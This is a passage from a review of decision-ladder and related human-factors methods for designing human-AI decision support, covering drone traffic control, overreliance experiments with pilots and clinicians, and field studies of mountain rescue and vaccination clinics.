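Each point on the Score, called a joint, marks a perception, decision or action at which the operator deals with the process through the interface. For example, seeing a predicted collision on the screen is a perception joint, and moving a zone is an action joint. A joint is a single point even if the activity takes several seconds, so the Score shows when activities happen better than how long they take.

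#### Drone traffic over a city

In *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021) used the framework to design a system for managing drones over cities. Air traffic controllers normally watch each aircraft and can handle about 7 to 15 in a sector. Drones over a city would cross the screen faster and could produce many conflicts in a short time. The researchers assumed that software would handle the movements of individual drones and asked what a human controller could still decide.

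Four people took part in the first workshop. Three worked with air traffic control, and the fourth worked with incidents and airport equipment and flew drones as a hobby. They tried out a traffic simulator by setting up geofences, which are areas that drones may not enter. The researchers used the recording to identify 19 potential problems, including noise, football matches, police operations and rogue drones. The participants repeatedly mentioned "The Computer in Brussels", their name for a central system whose instructions they simply follow.

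The researchers then wrote five scenarios and showed one of them to five people with experience of air traffic control. In one part, an ambulance helicopter approaches a hospital. The participants asked what would happen if the helicopter landed somewhere else, and whether the operator would have time to react. If not, they concluded, someone would have to automate or delegate the response. The discussion also showed that nobody had settled who should get priority in the air or who should decide this.

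For the Score, the researchers concentrated on another part of the scenario, in which drones from two nearby delivery hubs keep crossing paths. They played it several times in the simulator themselves, and this led them to change the task. In the original version, the controller dealt with the conflicts once the drones were in the air. It seemed more useful to simulate the traffic first and resolve the conflicts before authorising the flights. The recorded episode follows this revised version:

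| Time (minutes and seconds) | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 0:13 | Adds the two planned delivery services |
| 1:06 | Fast-forwards to see the traffic once it has fully developed |
| 1:08 | Sees predicted conflicts |
| 1:33 | Decides that the conflicts over the hubs justify stepping in |
| 1:47 | Adds a geofence around each hub that lets in only its own drones |
| 2:08 | Fast-forwards again to check the effect |
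| 2:15 | Sees that drones still conflict between the hubs |
| 2:40 | Changes the flight levels of one service |
| 2:54 | Sees that the conflict has gone |
| 3:23 | Decides that the problem is solved |

The full record has 31 joints, of which 15 are perceptions, 10 are decisions and 6 are actions. All the decisions are on the top three levels, and all the perceptions and actions are on levels 2 and 3. The operator decides what kind of problem there is and how many conflicts are acceptable, then changes general plans and their local details. No joint is on level 1, because the drone services handle steering.

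This pattern helps to explain the paper's point about human autonomy, defined as the freedom to reason without constraints from authority or preconceptions. A controller may be free to choose where to put a geofence but unable to question the plan that made it necessary. Software can also limit which plans people think of. The researchers had assumed that drones would fly freely except where something restricted them, so they considered fixed or moving geofences for the helicopter. They suggest that giving the helicopter its own tube would have been easier to think of if the simulator had divided the sky into tubes.

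The time of 3 minutes 23 seconds does not measure how quickly a working controller would solve the problem. The researchers designed the task, played the operator and decided which level each joint belonged to. The time also includes planning with a fast-forward function that is unavailable in live traffic. The episode demonstrates what the method records, and the workshops give separate evidence of what a few experienced people found difficult.

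The Score also leaves out much of what the autonomous system does. In the simulator, every change to the airspace makes the drone services renegotiate the flight plans already in progress. Lundberg and colleagues excluded the system's internal workings, so the Score doesn't show these negotiations. The operator finds out whether a geofence has worked by fast-forwarding and watching the traffic. To see how quickly the operator and a second operator or a delivery company responded to each other, an analyst would need to add the other party's processes to the Score.

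### Cognitive information flow analysis

Robots at the scene of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attack raise a different problem, because one reading may be useful to many people. They can include the specialist who controls the robot, teammates near it, a team leader, several chiefs further up the chain of command, a logistics specialist and the manager of the area where crews assemble. Researchers at Vanderbilt University developed cognitive information flow analysis to design human-robot systems for this kind of work, with help from emergency management experts in Nashville.

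The analyst starts with two existing analyses, a goal-directed task analysis, which identifies the decisions and information that a person's goals require, and a modified cognitive work analysis. The analyst then traces each piece of information from the function or person that produces it, through any changes made to it, to those who use it.

Suppose a robot measures radiation in a station. The specialist combines the reading with the robot's position to show which platform is contaminated. The team leader uses that location to keep people away, while the logistics specialist uses it to order protective suits. The two can act in parallel, but both need the location first. If it reaches them only through a chief who is handling 20 other messages, that chief is a bottleneck, even if everyone decides sensibly.

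An information flow map for finding the radiation source would cover where to send the robot next, what to compare its readings with and when to stop. Cognitive information flow analysis covers the whole system and can include many users. It shows who needs the source's location and what must happen before they get it. The two diagrams could complement each other, with the map showing how one function in the larger diagram turns readings into a location.

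The published case study applied the method to task and work analyses that the developers already had. It shows how the method can connect separate results that analysts would otherwise keep in large tables. However, an omission in the original analyses can carry over into the diagram. If nobody has recorded that a teammate's protective mask makes speech hard to understand, the diagram may show a clear flow of information from that teammate to the leader when much of it is lost.

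### The SADE Ladder

Beringer, Karran and colleagues (2025), in *The Situation Awareness, Decision, and Execution (SADE) Ladder*, argue that to act autonomously, an AI system must develop its own situation awareness and be able to execute its decisions. Situation awareness usually means understanding what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Their ladder combines theories of situation awareness, decision-making and action planning in one framework.

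Rasmussen's ladder already covers this sequence, but the SADE Ladder connects the parts to three fields of research that have mostly studied them separately. It also identifies smaller functions within each part and their different mental demands, so designers can derive requirements from them. For example, a designer could check separately whether an ambulance program has the right information about the roads, chooses a suitable crew, and can carry out a new plan when a driver turns off the route.

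Beringer and colleagues also consider networks that contain several AI systems. They want people to understand where in the network a system's intelligence lies and the reasons for its decisions and plans. If one program ranks emergency calls and another assigns crews, a dispatcher who sees an odd assignment needs to know which program to check. The second program may have worked correctly from a bad ranking by the first, which an explanation of the crew assignment alone would not reveal.

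The SADE Ladder is a conceptual framework, and its value to designers depends on whether its categories help them find problems they would have missed with an ordinary ladder. Its separation of awareness from choice looks useful for this. The framework is partly meant to produce systems that people trust and accept, but it is weaker as evidence about trust because people may trust a clear explanation of a poor decision.

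### Timing, handovers and missing replies

The two-layer ladder described earlier shows which activities belong to a machine. With several actors, an analyst also needs to find out when information moves, who receives it and whether anything comes back. The methods differ most in these respects:

| Method | Timing | Handovers | Missing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision wheel | Separates work at the same time from work at different times | Lines between people's ladders | A line in one direction with none coming back |
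| Joint Control Framework | Places each joint on a time axis | Joints between an operator and a process | A long gap after an action, if the chart includes the process that should respond |
| Cognitive information flow analysis | Shows what must come first and what can happen in parallel | Information that one function or person produces and another uses | Information that somebody needs but does not receive |
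| SADE Ladder | Gives the order from awareness to execution | Points where people need to understand a system's reasons | A decision or plan that reaches somebody without its reasons |

On a decision wheel, a missing line may mean that nobody needs to reply or that the analyst forgot to ask. A 12-second gap in the Score is similarly ambiguous, because the operator could have been waiting for an answer, thinking or doing something that the chart leaves out. Analysts can deal with this by asking, for each handover, who needs to know that it succeeded, as in the "passes back" column for the nurse and the AI system.

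The ambulance that crosses the golf course shows why an analyst might combine methods. A wheel would include the dispatcher's radio call to the driver. A Score would show how long the program took to send new directions after the driver turned, and whether they arrived before the driver reached the next junction. Cognitive information flow analysis would most directly reveal that the program needs information about the blocked road that nobody has given it. An analyst would still have to decide who should report the blockage. The driver has the best view of the road but is busy driving, while the dispatcher has time to type but knows only what her colleague said.

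## Which breakdowns do the models predict, and do experiments confirm them?

Once an analyst has added a machine to a decision ladder or an information flow map, the diagram can show where the shared decision is likely to fail. The cases of the nurse, the dispatcher, the trader and the repair technician contain five such breakdowns:

| Breakdown | Where it appears on the diagrams | What an analyst would expect |
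|---|---|---|
| The person approves without the states of knowledge needed to judge | A shunt that bypasses the system state, options or goals and ends at the person's approval | The person accepts wrong advice |
| What only the person knows never reaches the algorithm | An empty "passes back" entry | The advice is wrong whenever the missing fact matters |
| The AI enters only at the end, with a finished recommendation | The machine's first visible result is a target state or a task | The person checks the machine's answer instead of working one out |
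| The person has to take over midway | Activities that move from the machine to the person when trouble starts | The person is slow or makes mistakes, because the earlier states are missing |
| The two strategies share no step that can be checked | Two information flow maps with only the result in common | The person cannot find where the machine went wrong |

Researchers can test a decision ladder by using it to predict what should go wrong and then running an experiment to check. Results from experiments run for other reasons may also fit a ladder, but they are weaker support because the theory those researchers started with explains them at least as well. Of the experiments described here, only the missile study by Cummings and Guerlain began with a ladder.

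### Approving without the knowledge to judge

Cummings and Guerlain reasoned that if the computer chose a missile and needed only the controller's approval, or went ahead unless she vetoed it, a controller who had bypassed the earlier states of knowledge might accept the choice even if it was wrong. They tried out recommendations on students before building a realistic prototype.

Seventy undergraduates from a course on human-machine interfaces had about an hour and a half of training, including six practice sessions. Six did poorly on a quiz about reading the display, and the remaining 64 each completed two trials about five minutes apart. In each trial, they heard a scenario, looked at a map of missiles and targets at the front of the classroom, and circled a missile on a printed decision matrix while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch.

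The matrix listed the missiles down the side and the targets across the top. A number in a cell gave the time left to send that missile to that target. In one of the two trials, the matrix also had circles that ranked the possible missiles from white (a poor fit) to black (the best). The ranking accounted for the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could keep circling. Half of the students also had an intelligence report that the ranking left out and that made its top choice wrong.

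Students decided faster with the ranking (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001), which accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in decision time that the other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = .374). The ranking had no significant effect on how many students chose the right missile (p = .222). Among students who had the ranking, accuracy was lower when its recommendation was wrong (p = .024). Their decision times did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations, so the times provide no evidence that the conflict with the intelligence report made them stop and think.

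Cummings and Guerlain used the McNemar test, which is for pairs of yes-or-no results from the same people, for both comparisons of accuracy. The test excludes everyone whose two results match and checks whether the others changed more often in one direction. It suits the comparison between working with and without the ranking, because every student did both.

The p-value of .024 is unreliable because it comes from a paired test, and the students were probably in two separate groups. The paper's description suggests that each student had the ranking only once, so half saw a right recommendation and half a wrong one, with no pairs to compare. The analysis of decision times also points to two groups, since it has 62 degrees of freedom, which is what 64 students in two groups would give. The test may instead have paired each student's recommendation (right or wrong) with their answer (right or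 wrong). In that case it compared students who resisted wrong advice with students who made a mistake despite right advice, which doesn't test whether mistakes were more common after wrong recommendations. Fisher's exact test would suit separate groups better, but the paper gives the counts only as bars in a chart. The chart does show more wrong answers after wrong recommendations.

Accuracy may also have dropped because students with a wrong recommendation had an extra report to take into account, which could have made the problem harder with or without the ranking. The paper does not report a comparison with a group given the report but no ranking, which would have separated the two explanations. The test was also of a milder case than the one predicted. The students could see the whole matrix and had to circle an answer themselves, whereas the prediction was about a computer that needs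 only approval.

Even a clear result could have been predicted without the ladder. Cummings and Guerlain cite earlier work by Mosier and Skitka, who had found that people rely on automated recommendations and pay less attention to contradictory information. The ladder's contribution was to identify which states of knowledge were at risk in a job that nobody did yet. Because of the results, the designers left recommendations out of the next prototype, which they called a conservative choice for a new weapon control system. They based this choice not only on the result with the disputed p-value but also on an earlier experiment with pilots. Accurate advice helped those pilots deal with ice on their aircraft, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than those given none.

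Later experiments on simpler tasks give a better idea of when people approve wrong advice. In the Munich doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zelun Tony Zhang (2025) calls it overreliance when a person accepts a wrong recommendation. This term is broader than automation bias because it also covers cases where the person had no evidence against the recommendation. It can include sensible behaviour, since it is reasonable to rely on a system that is almost always right, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

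In one experiment, 47 people used AI recommendations to help them identify people's professions from short biographies. Some did all 50 biographies in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, with breaks of at least an hour meant to prevent complacency. But in both groups, people agreed with the AI more often as they went on, accepted more of its wrong answers and spent less time on each decision. This fits the earlier concern that accepting what the screen shows could become another of the dispatcher's rules.

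In two experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people also relied on AI less appropriately when decisions were hard. In one, conducted online with 200 people, the researchers treated a biography as harder the more the participants disagreed about it. In the other, with 34 people, they used recordings of brain activity to estimate the mental workload of recognising images. On the ladder, a person who can't work out the system state has nothing to compare the recommendation with, so a hard decision has much the same effect as a shunt. But none of these experiments used a ladder or measured what people knew when they accepted the advice.

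Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, similarly concludes from 10 datasets, including ones on medical diagnosis and recognising misinformation, that people could not distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice well enough. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on a person's approval to catch errors.

### Knowledge that never reaches the algorithm

In the missile experiment, the recommendation was wrong because the ranking did not account for the intelligence report. The students had the report and could overrule the ranking, but they could not add the report to its inputs. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave professional pilots a similar problem.

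Thirty-two pilots from four German airlines dealt with three emergencies in a flight simulator, using a tablet that helped them choose an airport to divert to. Each pilot used one of four versions, with eight pilots per version. The first showed a table of nearby airports and their data. The second recommended airports once the emergency had begun. The third gave hints during both normal flight and the emergency, highlighting possible problems such as a strong crosswind, but never recommended an airport. The fourth combined hints with recommendations. The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not from machine learning.

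In the last emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land there. The system, which had no data on traffic, recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had run out of room. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. If pilots asked about traffic, the researchers told them Hanover was filling up.

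| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The missing fact was ordinary professional knowledge. Four other pilots had brought up the traffic without prompting in a focus group about the scenario. In the main study, the two pilots with recommendations who avoided Hanover both did so because of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations so that they could think for themselves. The algorithm lacked the fact, and its recommendation also seems to have made pilots less likely to think of it. An empty "passes back" entry shows only the first part of this breakdown.

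The researchers compared each AI version with the plain table, though the numbers were small. They used a one-sided Fisher's exact test because they expected AI to increase overreliance. The difference was significant for recommendations (p = .02) but not for hints (p = .14) or the combination (p = .28). Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as those with the table, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39.18.

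*Beyond Recommendations* does not report a statistical test comparing recommendations with hints. The same one-sided calculation gives p = .30 for 6 of 8 against 4 of 8, and p = .16 for 6 of 8 against 3 of 8. The study is therefore fair evidence that recommendations can make pilots overlook what the system lacks, but only weak evidence that hints are safer. Hints could mislead too. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, which was a good alternative. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they knew the runways were usable.

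Pilots could edit the criteria behind the recommendations, but this did not help with traffic because traffic was not one of the criteria. A designer can add a missing factor once somebody has identified it, but the person still has to notice when the machine lacks a fact that nobody foresaw.

### A finished recommendation at the end

Designers often describe decision aids as support even when the aids do part of the person's thinking. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that such aids often automate the analysis unintentionally. A system that recommends an option has already analysed the situation, separately from the person. The person then starts from the system's output and becomes more like a passive supervisor.

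Holmberg and colleagues see problems even in designs meant to keep people thinking. Evaluative AI, for example, gives evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the choice to the person. But the person usually takes no part in generating the evidence, so some of the analysis is still automated. Other systems ask people for their own judgement before showing the recommendation. Holmberg and colleagues point out that this leaves two separate analyses, and the person still has to make sense of the machine's answer afterwards. They prefer designs that prompt reflection, such as a program that asks the decision maker questions about their own analysis.

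They argue conceptually and report no experiment. They accept that a high level of automation may be suitable when little is at stake or time is very short. If designers meant a system to help only with the choice, the unintended automation appears on the ladder as a shaded box for identifying.

Zhang describes the effect on the person as backward reasoning. Someone who receives a finished recommendation starts from the conclusion and looks for reasons to accept or reject it, rather than reasoning forward by collecting information, interpreting it and working towards a choice. Checking a recommendation is an extra task that can take as much effort as the original decision. Eight pilots who discussed early versions of the tablet said they would not trust AI blindly, but also didn't want to have to question every recommendation.

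The simulator study shows the difference most clearly in a medical emergency. A passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system favoured Casablanca. Pilots who had only recommendations tended to start with Casablanca and look for reasons against it. During normal flight, pilots with hints had often already prepared a plan for an urgent landing. Those who also had recommendations could use them to confirm the plan.

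Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone. The p-value was .073, which the researchers counted as significant because they used a threshold of .1 as well as the usual .05. In an engine failure, pilots decided 85 to 119 seconds faster with the three AI versions than with the plain table. They were no faster with recommendations alone than with hints alone in either case. When Hamburg closed and there was no hurry, decision times did not differ significantly between versions.

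Zhang suggests introducing recommendations towards the end, after the system has helped the person with the earlier steps. The difficulty is with recommendations that arrive without this help. Pilots' opinions were also divided. Of the 32 pilots, 17 found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the main benefit was seeing so much relevant information quickly, which even the plain table provided.

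#### Information first, then a recommendation

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested a display of this kind with 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff trained to treat serious injuries. The participants watched 12 simulated emergencies and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish.

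Participants had no AI for three of the 12 patients. For another three, a display collected the findings as a voice reported them. For the remaining six, the display also gave risk estimates and recommendations once the voice had finished. The researchers controlled the simulated AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | p |
|---|---|---|
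| Information against no AI | 1.26 | .33 |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | .01 |
| Information and recommendation against information | 1.44 | .15 |

Only the display with a recommendation was significantly better than no AI. This complicates the case against finished recommendations, because information alone should have helped participants with the left leg of the ladder but had no clear benefit. However, the two displays did not differ significantly, and the estimate for information alone is less precise because participants had it for only half as many patients. The experiment also did not test the breakdown directly, because no condition gave participants a recommendation alone.

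The timing makes it harder to tell how much the recommendations contributed. In 134 of the 408 decisions in that condition, participants had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared. After a correct recommendation, they changed a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times. Answers they settled on while the voice was still speaking were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for information alone, even though the displays were identical up to that point. These percentages should be treated with caution, because an answer that somebody changed after seeing a recommendation counts towards the later period.

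The correctness of a recommendation did not significantly affect how accurate participants' decisions were, and participants switched to a wrong answer after a wrong recommendation only twice. Many had already formed an opinion by the time they saw the recommendation. One emergency physician said that a recommendation they hadn't expected was useful even if it was wrong, because it made them pause to think. This fits Zhang's account of forward reasoning, although 12 of the 35 participants ignored the recommendations entirely.

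#### Keeping the two judgements apart

Berger examined an arrangement in which a person and an AI answer independently, without the person seeing the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. In all 10 datasets, this was more accurate than giving a person AI advice. In the four datasets that also included explanations from the AI, it was better in almost all cases.

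A calculation with invented figures shows why this can work even if nobody is good at spotting bad advice. Suppose that people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, the AI 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases. They disagree in 38 per cent, and the second person gets 70 per cent of those right, which adds 26.6 percentage points. The total is 82.6 per cent, slightly better than the AI alone. The gain is smaller if the people and the AI tend to fail on the same hard cases.

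The arrangement needs a second person to handle disagreements, which would be 38 per cent of cases in this example. That may be practical for reading X-rays, but perhaps not for a nurse at 2 a.m. It also stops the person and the AI from exchanging information, so neither can correct a mistake in what the other has. Berger's comparison supports keeping the judgements independent, but it does not show the best point on a decision ladder for AI to enter.

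#### Changing when the advice arrives

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a more direct comparison, a randomised trial in which two groups of doctors used the same AI system for medical diagnosis. One group could enter the case and use the system from the start. The other first wrote their own assessment with the help of conventional sources, then pasted it into the system with the case and received a second opinion.

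The groups differ in more than timing, because the system in the second-opinion group also receives the doctor's conclusions. The entry for what passes back to the system is therefore no longer empty. If that group did better, it could be because the doctors had thought first or because the AI had more information. A third group, whose system received the case but not the doctor's answer, would separate these explanations.

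Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure responded faster, with similar accuracy, when AI recommendations came before their own decision. They also cite studies in which delaying the advice made people less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. A delay can therefore reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject some good advice.

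Other studies vary the form of AI support but don't measure the quality of decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compared recommendations, evidence, both together and Evaluative AI, and found similar mental workload in all four. This doesn't settle whether evidence makes people think more, because workload is not the same as engagement. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) varied whether AI described findings or gave a diagnosis, and whether it did so alongside the clinical information or after it. The study measured patients' trust, which doesn't show whether decisions were good because patients may trust a bad one.

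La Rosa and Beretta (2025), in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, point out that researchers have mostly tested deliberate obstacles, such as making people wait for an AI system's answer or ask for it, with one person and one system. They suspect that obstacles that help in this setting may not help in a larger organisation, and could even be counterproductive. For instance, if a dispatcher pauses to think, a driver may be left waiting for instructions.

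### Taking over midway

Li and Burns's decision ladders suggest that a trader who stops a trend-following program will need longer to take over than one who was making some of the choices all along. Li and Burns did not test this on traders, but the result of an air traffic control experiment is consistent with it.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave people a simulated control task in which automation helped them detect aircraft on conflicting paths. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people had to resolve it themselves, and those with a lower degree of automation did so faster than those with a higher degree.

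One explanation is that people with less automation had done more of the earlier activities and so had some of the knowledge they needed. They may also have been paying closer attention. The researchers designed the experiment to find out whether workload, fatigue, trust and engagement predict how well people take over. To test the first explanation, which comes from the ladder, they would also have to establish what each person knew about the aircraft at the moment of failure. They could then compare people who were equally attentive but had different information.

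Lost attention is a serious competing explanation, because people who are out of the loop may not be watching at all. Missing knowledge and lost attention often occur together, but they call for different designs, since a better summary of the situation helps only if the person looks at it.

Both were present when an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in March 2018. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the crash as a case of failed human oversight. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her in turn as another vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before the impact and gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

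On a ladder, the car was on the left leg for more than five seconds, with an alert and an unstable system state, and passed neither on to the driver. It then left her with an action she had no time to carry out. An earlier warning that the car could not classify something ahead might have given her time to look up and brake. Nobody can tell from this one crash whether she would have reacted, and there were many other problems, including the company's poor safety culture.

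A handover can also fail when there is more time. Chiodo and colleagues describe the fire alarm at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, which was not an AI system. It alerted the employee on duty in the monitoring office with the message "fire", but did not give the exact location, which was needed to act on the alert. A guard went to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. The employee was also new and unsupervised. An analyst who had filled in the state of information for each party would have noticed before the fire that the message lacked the location, provided that the ladder included the guard.

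### No shared step to check

When people can't check an AI system's work partway through, a common response is to add an explanation. Some versions of Zhang's experiments with biographies and images included explanations showing which features had most influenced the AI's answer.

For easy biographies, explanations helped people reject wrong answers. The benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones, explanations tended to increase overreliance. Explanations had no significant effect in the image experiment, though there were signs they might help with easy images. Zhang concludes that recommendations and explanations work best as a second opinion, when people already know the answer or have some idea of it.

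Highlighting features does not give the two strategies a shared step. If the word "patients" counts towards "physician", a reader can see that the AI used it but still has to decide what it implies, since nurses and dentists also have patients. By contrast, a repair technician can check an intermediate result such as "the fault is in modules 9 to 12" by measuring the signal.

Zhang cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made answers easier to check. This suggests that the effort of checking may matter more than the number of shared steps. The technician with the classifier needed only two measurements to check its answer.

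*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) comes closer to the breakdown by giving people an AI workflow with visible intermediate steps. The 233 participants, in four groups, put some effort into the steps and the supporting documents. On average, though, they were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the AI alone. People with access to AI can therefore do worse overall than the AI they are checking, even when many of them can see its steps. The average includes the control group, so it doesn't show whether the steps helped.

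One version of the workflow also increased participants' mental workload, which is a problem for a nurse or a pilot who has other things to do while checking each step. Chiodo and colleagues expect frequent exchanges between people and AI to give people more chances to catch errors, but warn that many small exchanges can hide superficial engagement. If a person approves intermediate steps without the knowledge to judge them, the first breakdown recurs at each step.

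## What have studies of real work found with these tools?

Mountain rescue teams in Britain use drones to search for missing people. Software that picks out a possible person in the camera images could reduce the work of watching the screen, but the team would still have to decide how to respond to each detection. In *Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes*, Hart, Steane and colleagues (2023) drew a ladder of that decision to find out what a future aid should show.

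### Drone teams in search and rescue

The researchers interviewed five volunteers from mountain rescue teams in England, Scotland and Wales, whose experience included searching on foot, piloting drones and managing searches. The volunteers read a hypothetical case of a person missing in a national park and described how a team would respond with or without a drone. The interviewers drew on a set of 95 prompts written for studying pilots, using 30 for a search on foot and 33 for a search with a drone. Two researchers combined the answers into one ladder, and an independent expert checked that it matched what rescue teams do.

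The ladder starts when the payload operator, who watches the drone's images, notices something that might be the missing person. The screen gives the operator limited information, so a sighting is more complicated to check than an object found on the ground. The team can compare the drone's position with the place where the person was last seen, and may dismiss the sighting if, for example, an elderly walker could not have covered the distance. Trees and terrain in the picture help the operator judge the object's size, shape and movement. The team also needs to know how much battery the drone has left and which searchers are free. The search manager, who directs the effort from a control vehicle, then decides how to respond. An experienced manager may leap straight from the system state to the task.

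The team still needs the left leg of the ladder after making the decision. While planning the flight, the pilot and payload operator may look up the position of the sighting again. They also keep checking that the drone stays in sight and no more than 120 metres above the ground, as UK rules required. Hart and colleagues draw these checks as shunts from planning back to the information and the system state. An aid that cleared the details of a sighting as soon as somebody accepted it would therefore remove facts the team may still need.

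The ladder led to three main recommendations for the aid, each of which could make a shortcut possible. The last column follows from the order of the states on the ladder:

| What the aid would do | Shortcut | States that the shortcut skips |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and label a possible sighting | Alert to task | Information, system state, options, chosen goal, target state |
| Show the sighting's size, movement, speed and distance travelled next to the detection | Information to task | System state, options, chosen goal, target state |
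| List the available teams and drones for the search manager, most suitable first | Options to procedure | Chosen goal, target state, task |

Hart and colleagues present these shortcuts as ways to support the team, whereas Cummings and Guerlain treat a similar bypass as a possible source of error. The volunteers seem to have shared some of that concern, as they indicated that they would probably not take an automatic detection at face value and would look for other information to support it. Showing the evidence next to the detection addresses this by giving the operator something to check.

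The ranked list is riskier because the best response can depend on details that nobody has entered. The list would take account of battery life, the time available and the type of person who is missing, but not, for example, that the noise of a drone may frighten a vulnerable person into hiding from the rescuers. A manager who knows this about the missing person might keep the drone away, but may not think of it when starting from the top of the list.

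Nobody had built the aid when the study appeared. The ladder records what five people said they would do in a case they had read about, and the researchers ask for further validation before anyone treats it as an accurate account of rescue work. The volunteers were also predicting their own behaviour when they talked about automatic detections. In the flight simulator study described earlier, pilots had said in a focus group that they would not trust AI blindly, yet most of those later given only recommendations chose the airport that was filling up.

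The interviewers also asked how the volunteers would interpret a confidence estimate from the software, but the discussion of the results does not cover this. A designer still can't tell whether "70 per cent likely to be a person" would help the operator or just add another number to interpret. One ladder may also not be enough for all drone missions. Hart and colleagues list five kinds, including mapping terrain and broadcasting messages to possible victims through a loudspeaker, and suggest modelling more specific missions in future.

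Banks, Plant and Stanton (2020), in *Leaps and shunts*, had taken a similar approach to airliners. They interviewed six commercial pilots about an engine oil leak and used the resulting ladder to suggest features for a flight deck decision aid. Researchers had traditionally used models of decision-making to explain why something went wrong, and Banks and colleagues wanted to know whether the same models could help before a design existed. Their study shows that a ladder can generate ideas for an aid, but pilots would need to use the finished aid to establish whether those ideas are good.

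### Unfamiliar faults and a modified ladder

The rescue volunteers and pilots described situations that people in their jobs can prepare for. Lilburne and Hassall (2019) changed the ladder diagram in *Modifications to the Decision Ladder to match frontline workers' critical decision making*. The standard ladder has few boxes at the top, which can make it hard to record how somebody reasons about an unfamiliar fault.

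In an invented example, the pressure in a refinery column is rising, and the operator knows of no fault that would explain all the readings. She thinks of two possible causes and works out how each would develop over the next ten minutes. She looks for an action that would be safe in either case, reduces the flow into the column slightly and watches what happens. On the standard ladder, most of this has to fit into the boxes for predicting consequences and evaluating options, with perhaps a return to observing.

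A designer could help her with a program that predicts how the pressure will change, or with one that suggests a safe test to distinguish between the two causes. Both programs would be in roughly the same area of the standard ladder, although they do different jobs and would fail in different ways. A wrong prediction may make her think she has more time than she does, while a bad test could make the fault worse.

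Rasmussen thought that trained operators needed the top of the ladder mainly in very unusual situations, so the ladder gives little detail about the reasoning that matters most in those situations. Adding boxes would let an analyst record this reasoning more accurately, but a diagram that matches what workers do more closely would not necessarily help designers produce better aids.

*Lessons from Experienced Operators*, by Northcott, Hancock and Bartlett, describes a project in Australia's water industry that uses a modified decision ladder to record how operators make both everyday decisions and urgent ones with competing priorities. They chose their case study from a review of ten years of the industry's conference papers, and they want to use the results to train new operators. Conference papers are an easy source of cases, but an analyst who reads one can't ask the operator what she looked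 at next or which options she rejected. According to Northcott and colleagues, analysts have also applied the modified template in healthcare, aviation, shipping and process industries.

### Leftover doses in vaccination clinics

In *Understanding Human Factors Challenges on the Front Lines*, Tennant, Tetui and colleagues (2022) built a decision ladder by watching people work at six COVID-19 mass vaccination clinics in the Region of Waterloo, Ontario, in May and June 2021. The clinics included a high school gymnasium, a vacant warehouse and a conference centre, and handled between about 500 and 5,000 people a day. Two researchers spent roughly 71 hours observing the clinics and asking staff questions as they worked. None of the clinics used AI for the decision the researchers modelled.

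That decision was how to avoid wasting vaccine at the end of the day. Each vial contained several doses, and staff had to thaw the vaccine in advance and use it within a limited time. They could pool what remained in several vials to make extra doses. If they prepared too many doses, they had to find more people to vaccinate before closing time, sometimes by approaching passers-by, but if they prepared too few, people had to wait or go home.

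Two members of staff shared most of the information. The clinic lead tracked the people still expected, and the vaccine lead tracked the doses. They often used separate paper forms or spreadsheets, and neither could calculate reliably without up-to-date figures from the other. When about 50 people remained, the clinic lead often stopped letting people in while the leads counted the doses. A late cancellation could make the count wrong again.

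#### What observation added

Interviews alone might have produced a tidy ladder with one box for counting people and another for counting doses. In the clinics, the researchers found many ways for the counts to go wrong:

- The booking website did not include walk-ins, and two members of staff could count the same walk-in twice.
- A duplicate appointment looked like an extra person who needed a dose.
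- People who did not want their details in the province's online system appeared only on paper forms.
- If a vaccinator found that somebody was ineligible, the spare dose stayed out of the count until the vaccinator reported it.

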